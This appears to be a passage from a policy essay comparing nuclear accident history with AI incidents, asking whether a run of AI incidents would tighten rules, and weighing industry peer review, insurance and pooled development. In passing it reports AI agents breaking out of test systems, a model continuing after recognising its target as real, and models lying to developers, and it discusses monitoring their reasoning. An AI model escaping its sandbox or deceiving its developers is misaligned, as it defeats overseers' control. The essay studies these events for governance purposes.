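The following invented figures show how differently erosion and numbing hold rules back, and they measure nothing real. Suppose that each accident adds 10 units of strictness, and that 5 percent of the total then disappears each year. Take the actual gaps between the three reactor accidents, about 7 and 25 years. Just after the third accident the total is

$$10\,(1 + 0.95^{25} + 0.95^{32}) \approx 14.7.$$

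Without erosion, the total would be 30. If instead nothing erodes but numbing makes each step half as large as the one before, three accidents give $10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5$, and the total can never exceed 20, however many more accidents follow.

| Assumption | After 1st | Before 2nd | After 2nd | Before 3rd | After 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps, no erosion | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Equal steps, 5% lost each year | 10 | 7.0 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
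| Each step half the last, no erosion | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Each step half the last, 5% lost each year | 10 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 3.3 | 5.8 |

With erosion alone, the rules are looser just before the third accident (4.7) than just before the second (7.0), even though people react as strongly as ever. The 25 quiet years between the two accidents remove 12.3 units, more than the second accident added, so the rules do not tighten like a ratchet. With both erosion and numbing, the rules are looser after the third accident than after the first.

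A steady 5 percent is unrealistic because real rules weakened unevenly. The halving is just as arbitrary, and the polls and construction figures for reactors show little sign of such a regular pattern.

The time between accidents affects erosion but not numbing. If six incidents came a month apart and each added 10 units, the total would reach about 59 even with 5 percent eroding each year. If instead each step were half the last, starting at 10, the total would be less than 20. AI incidents in 2026 came weeks apart, so over a similar run numbing could limit how much the rules tighten far more than erosion would.

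## Would AI incidents tighten rules as reactor accidents did?

Numbing is only one reason a run of AI incidents might change little. Each reactor accident led to new rules where certain conditions were already in place. The NRC could impose requirements after Three Mile Island because it already licensed every American reactor, and governments could write two treaties within months of Chernobyl partly because the IAEA had published guidelines to work from. Eight such conditions stand out, and AI meets only some of them.

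### Eight conditions

| Condition | How it helped with reactors | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm with a clear cause | Scientists traced the fallout of 1986 to the Soviet Union | Partly: the cause is often clear, but the harm has been slight |
| A known technical fix | Operators could add valve indicators and portable pumps | For test systems, yes; for the models' behaviour, no |
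| Few, fixed sites | Inspectors could work full time at every plant | For training, mostly; for models that people have downloaded, no |
| A licensing regulator | The NRC wrote new duties into existing licences | Not in the United States |
| Draft texts | The IAEA had guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | Within countries, yes; between them, hardly |
| Harm across borders | Dozens of governments had the same complaint | Yes, but so far it is minor |
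| A shared reputation | Operators founded INPO and WANO | Less, because AI companies compete for customers |
| Years between accidents | Officials had time to investigate and write rules | No |

In 2026, investigators found it easier to establish what AI agents had done than to show that it had harmed anyone. A developer's logs record its agents' commands and often their written reasoning, whereas nobody saw the melted fuel at Three Mile Island until years after the accident. But the developer owns the logs, and without such records rival explanations can persist, as they did after the American outages in November.

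The public also heard of the AI break-ins only after the danger was over, when the companies announced them days or months later. At Three Mile Island, more than 100,000 people left home while nobody knew how the accident would end.

Engineers know how to repair the test systems that let the agents out, by cutting the machines off from the internet properly and monitoring runs as they happen. They have no comparable fix for a model that identifies its target as real and continues anyway. Developers can train it to do this less often, but they cannot yet find and replace the part of the model that causes the behavior.

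Training an AI model is easier to supervise than its use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making advanced chips are each done by only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear exporters' list of goods with both civil and military uses has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He expects that governments would need to watch only five to ten very large companies. His argument assumes that better models will keep needing far more computing power, and he grants that it would weaken if new methods reduced that need. Controls on training also don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

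The lack of a licensing system probably matters most. No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, so each new duty needs a new law or a company's consent. Many texts for such laws exist, including California's and Australia's. AI has no international equivalent of the IAEA's guidelines of the 1980s, and no established agency has experts whom both the American and Chinese governments trust to write such guidelines.

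AI models are also replaced much faster than reactors. The NRC took 19 months after Three Mile Island to publish its full list of requirements, but the reactors it covered then ran for decades. Anthropic's four break-ins involved four different models, and a rule about any one of them would soon have been out of date. On the other hand, a company can change its software overnight, so a backfit for AI may cost far less than one for a reactor.

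### Why the pattern might repeat

People who expect small AI incidents to change the rules can cite Three Mile Island, which injured nobody. A 1961 accident at an experimental army reactor in Idaho killed three operators but drew far less attention. Public reaction evidently depends on more than the amount of harm. When the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, many Americans already distrusted the nuclear industry, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it, had opened 12 days earlier. Contradictory statements from the plant's owner and the NRC increased the distrust.

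Americans have watched films about dangerous machines for decades, and many distrust large technology companies. Opponents of nuclear power had allies in the wider environmental movement. Opponents of data centers could be similar allies for critics of AI, though most of them care about water, land and electricity bills. This argument still rests on one accident, and the reaction to it in 1979 did not guarantee good rules.

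David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, thinks AI companies should copy INPO, the institute through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. He sits on INPO's advisory board. In the L.A. Times in September 2026, he distinguished between two things people call regulation. One is learning about new risks and telling companies how to avoid them, as INPO does. The other is making binding rules and punishing companies that break them. He thinks AI executives who call for regulation want the first, while some companies and apparently the Trump administration resist any intervention because they fear the second.

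Victor would start with the few large American developers and expand later. INPO borrows inspectors from its members, but he doubts that AI companies would lend their best engineers or risk their trade secrets. He would instead hire engineers who worry about the technology and pay them well. Anthropic has proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies. He thinks this idea is similar but lacks the necessary independence.

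Akhil Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) adopts Rees's description of nuclear operators as hostages of each other. Bhardwaj fears that a future incident could shut down an electricity grid or a water system. His mechanism differs somewhat from the one Rees found, though. Nuclear operators restrained each other because an accident at any plant would hurt them all, whereas Bhardwaj describes one reckless company pushing the others to follow, which makes them less careful.

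### What rivals gain from an accident

American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so an accident at one did not send its customers to another. AI companies sell to the same customers. Let $B$ be what a rival loses when an accident turns the public and officials against the whole industry, and $G$ what it gains from customers who leave the company responsible. The accident costs the rival

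$$K = B - G.$$

If $B$ is $3 billion and $G$ is $4 billion, the rival comes out $1 billion ahead and has no financial reason to send inspectors. These figures are invented, but the sign of $K$ probably depends on how bad the accident is. A modest break-in embarrasses one company, while a disaster that led Congress to restrict all AI companies would make $B$ much larger than $G$. AI companies may therefore be each other's hostages only for accidents worse than any so far.

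Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also points out that a careless developer can benefit from the good reputation of careful ones. He adds that even if every developer meant well, the chance that one of them would release something harmful by mistake would rise with the number deciding independently. A shared reputation can give companies a reason to hide faults as well as to correct them. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to expose bad practices at both companies, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

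INPO may be losing influence over the industry. Several companies planning new kinds of reactors are reluctant to join, according to SEJ's *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. Unlike the older utilities, which joined within months of a meltdown, these companies have never been through one.

### Substitutes for the NRC and the insurers

INPO could persuade companies because the NRC might step in if INPO failed. Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the American government seems to have lost its ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argues that the White House accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

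*Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways to govern AI models in use, rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest of four approaches. It marks three measures as blocked under that approach because a result means little unless somebody outside the industry vouches for it. The rating does not cover consortia with accredited laboratories or independent auditors, so on balance it supports creating an AI counterpart to INPO.

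OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been exploring such a body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. FINRA has legal backing that INPO lacks. Firms that sell securities to the public must generally belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees its rules. Unless Congress passed a law giving an AI version similar powers, any company could leave.

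AI companies that break their safety promises may already face punishment under consumer law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the White House accord as keeping the United States on a self-regulatory path. But the companies made their promises in public. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, could therefore punish a company that breaks them. Such a case could not make a weak promise stronger. The companies also choose their own auditors. Cato, which generally opposes heavy regulation, welcomes this because it avoids government licensing. However, this arrangement also lets a company pick a lenient auditor.

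Belfield's proposal is closer to the NRC's power to withhold a licence. Under it, governments would let a company collect the chips needed for the largest training runs only if it accepted oversight. Refusing would hurt a company, but only while a few suppliers control the chips.

Insurers could also put pressure on AI companies. Nuclear operators own a mutual insurer, which requires them to belong to INPO. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, proposes something similar for the largest AI developers. Insurance can make people careless because someone else will pay, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's checks outweigh that effect. Trout notes that an ordinary insurer already covered Three Mile Island's liability to the public before the accident. Since 1975, American law had also required all reactor owners to share the cost of a very large accident, but they would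 pay only after it happened, and they did not begin policing one another until 1979. He concludes that companies need to pay in advance into an insurer they own together. He would make the insurance compulsory, limit it to catastrophic risks, and bar companies from insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

Compulsory insurance would be hard to price because insurers would have no record of AI catastrophes. Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Companies also have less to fear if they expect the government to rescue them because their technology matters to national security. Above all, Congress would have to pass the requirement, so compulsory insurance depends on a government willing to act.

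### Who would recognise a warning?

An accident changes rules only if people see it as a sign of something worse. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), lists warning signs that have already drawn little response. Models have lied to their developers and tried to escape from test systems. People once thought a single such case would get the world's attention, but the real cases happened in contrived tests and only some of the time, so there was always a reason to dismiss them.

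A worse incident could also be confusing. If patients died after an AI model mismanaged hospital equipment, investigators might first blame a power cut or a faulty update. The public might have lost interest by the time investigators found the real cause.

The same work uses Covid-19 as an example. The pandemic might have come from a laboratory, yet in August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted around the world. Nobody has established where the virus came from, which weakens the example. It may show that a clear cause matters more than a prepared public. The United States also seemed inclined to stop funding such research, according to the work's own notes.

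Australia's response in 2026 supports a more hopeful reading. A parliamentary inquiry into AI was already under way when the government learned of the Medicare breach, and the preparation and the incident seem to have worked together. But people with a plan ready can also misuse a crisis. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks to justify an invasion, though Iraq had not carried them out.

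An AI disaster might also increase demand for AI, whereas nobody responded to a meltdown by asking for more reactors. If an attacker used AI to damage a power grid or design a virus, companies could offer a more capable model as the defence, and many governments would buy it. The case for buying such models would weaken if the defences kept failing, but by then companies might have released several more generations of them.

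### Can people survive the lesson?

The supplement's deeper objection is that an AI catastrophe may come with no comparable earlier accident to learn from. On this view, an AI system capable of defeating humanity would not make mistakes that let people stop it, so any disaster mild enough to survive would come from a weaker system. People might correct that system's faults and believe they had solved the problem. By contrast, even Chernobyl, probably close to the worst that a power reactor can do, left the rest of the world able to learn from it.

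Developers replace their models every few months, however, and the models' abilities are uneven. A model that is excellent at hacking may still misjudge its situation and fail visibly, as Mythos 5 did. So some warnings will probably come before the most capable systems do, but those early failures may not have the same cause as a later one that people would not survive.

A duty to report incidents, access for outside investigators and a tested way to shut a model down are useful either way, because they do not depend on predicting the exact failure. But governments could come to trust these measures too much. The Kemeny Commission found that American utilities had put too much trust in compliance with the NRC's rules.

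### Competition, engineering lessons and haste

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, and Anthropic gave a version of this reason when it loosened its policy in February. Victor worries that the huge sums companies are investing make any scheme vulnerable to those that delay or refuse to take part. A binding rule would help because it slows competitors equally, which may be why some executives ask for one, but it applies only within its own territory. American companies would still cite competition from China, and the American and Chinese governments have so far agreed only on a channel for incidents and on promises without details. Waiting might make agreement harder, since more companies could reach the frontier.

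Another view is that incidents matter more for what engineers learn from them than for the political will they create. The supplement gives the example of Apollo 1, whose crew of three died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA traced the probable causes to particular wiring, a leaking coolant line, flammable materials and the cabin's pure oxygen, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. Much of the lasting gain after Three Mile Island also came from such lessons, which led to better instruments, training and fault reports.

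According to the supplement, AI developers probably cannot learn this way, because they do not understand the inside of their models well enough to find what went wrong. That is true of the models' choices, but much of what failed in 2026 was ordinary, such as the isolation of the test machines, and can be fixed without understanding how a model thinks. The models' written reasoning also helped investigators. *Beyond Training* rates monitoring such reasoning as the one measure for which self-regulation is best suited. But companies will spread these lessons only if something obliges or encourages them to share faults, so even the engineering view depends on some political will.

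Rules made in haste could also do harm. CNAS warns against repeating the retreat from nuclear power in Japan and Germany after Fukushima. Keeping reactors shut there cost more than the new safety requirements did. After an AI disaster, a government could require monitoring and reporting without banning the technology. Drafting the rules in advance would reduce the haste.

### What the comparative research can show

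Writers on AI policy have compared warning shots in other fields and found that international agreements tended to follow when an institution already existed, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, a solution was workable and governments' interests aligned. The ozone layer is the standard example of success. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy it, scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By then the UN's environment agency had built a framework for negotiation, and the largest American producer was developing substitutes it could sell. AI companies have no comparable substitute that would let them profit from giving up their most capable models.

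Covid-19 was an enormous shock, and the World Health Organization already existed when it hit. Even so, the organization's members adopted only a limited pandemic treaty, in May 2025, five years after the virus spread, and the United States stayed out.

These comparisons rest on a few famous cases and rarely include forgotten events that could have been warnings. The writers also know how each case ended before they look for its causes. The conditions overlap, so a few cases cannot show which is decisive. Fukushima had a clear cause, an established agency and a drafted amendment, yet the result was a voluntary plan and a non-binding declaration. This suggests political interests can outweigh the other conditions, but it doesn't prove a general rule.

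For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz searched academic databases and the web and found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives people concepts, shows what failed and makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. For example, people can learn from finding out why the inspections used for uranium would not work for software.

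She excluded works that made no explicit recommendation for AI, so her review probably misses writers who think nuclear history has little to teach. Only one of her four groups of works concerns domestic safety rules, and that group is the newest and among the most optimistic. Works in it propose requiring developers to show that risks stay below a set limit, and advise deciding before an accident which events companies must report. California's definition left out the attack on Hugging Face, which shows why that advice matters. Because the review surveys proposals rather than outcomes, it cannot show whether accidents cause such rules.

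### From peer review to pooled development

Belfield describes how modest measures could grow into pooled AI development. Companies would first notify their governments of large training runs, and later they would need a risk assessment and perhaps approval. An international agency would then check each country's rules, and exporters would supply the most advanced chips only to countries that passed. Finally, the United States, its allies and private companies would begin a joint pilot project, expand it, absorb competing projects and seek agreements with adversaries. He expects this to take years or decades.

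This sequence does not require a disaster, because access to chips and the chance to share costs are the incentives. Belfield thinks that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could afford. European governments shared uranium enrichment plants partly to divide the cost. But AI companies have raised enormous sums on their own, and a partnership of American allies would exclude China.

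Pooling has one argument for it that it lacked for power reactors. Governments considered common ownership of nuclear technology because a peaceful programme can hide a military one. AI presents a similar problem because a model that finds software weaknesses for a defender can also find them for an attacker. An AI incident may therefore look like both an accident and an attack, and give governments both reasons for control.

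The same fear makes them reluctant to share. Hatz's review cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals will reject any plan that locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. They think the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other.

Accidents alone face a further difficulty. Suppose governments would pool AI development only after a disaster of severity $P$ or worse, and could recover only from disasters less severe than $R$. A disaster could then lead them to pool development in time only if

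$$P < R.$$

Chernobyl was below $P$ for reactors. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led to a serious proposal for common ownership, which failed, so $P$ may be very high. Nobody knows $R$ for AI. If the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is right, $R$ could be lower than $P$, in which case no incident would be both mild enough to survive and severe enough to make governments pool anything.

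It takes much less to bring about notification, audits and peer review. Australia and California have proposed some of these after incidents that hurt nobody, and the companies have accepted outside auditors without a law requiring it. The history of the IAEA also supports this. Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority. States then adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

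Governments might go further if they feared what a model could do, before it did any harm. Alarm over Mythos had already led to Trump's executive order in June. A demonstration of that kind does no damage, so there is nothing to recover from. But fear of a new technology can also lead governments to build their own, as Stalin did after Hiroshima.
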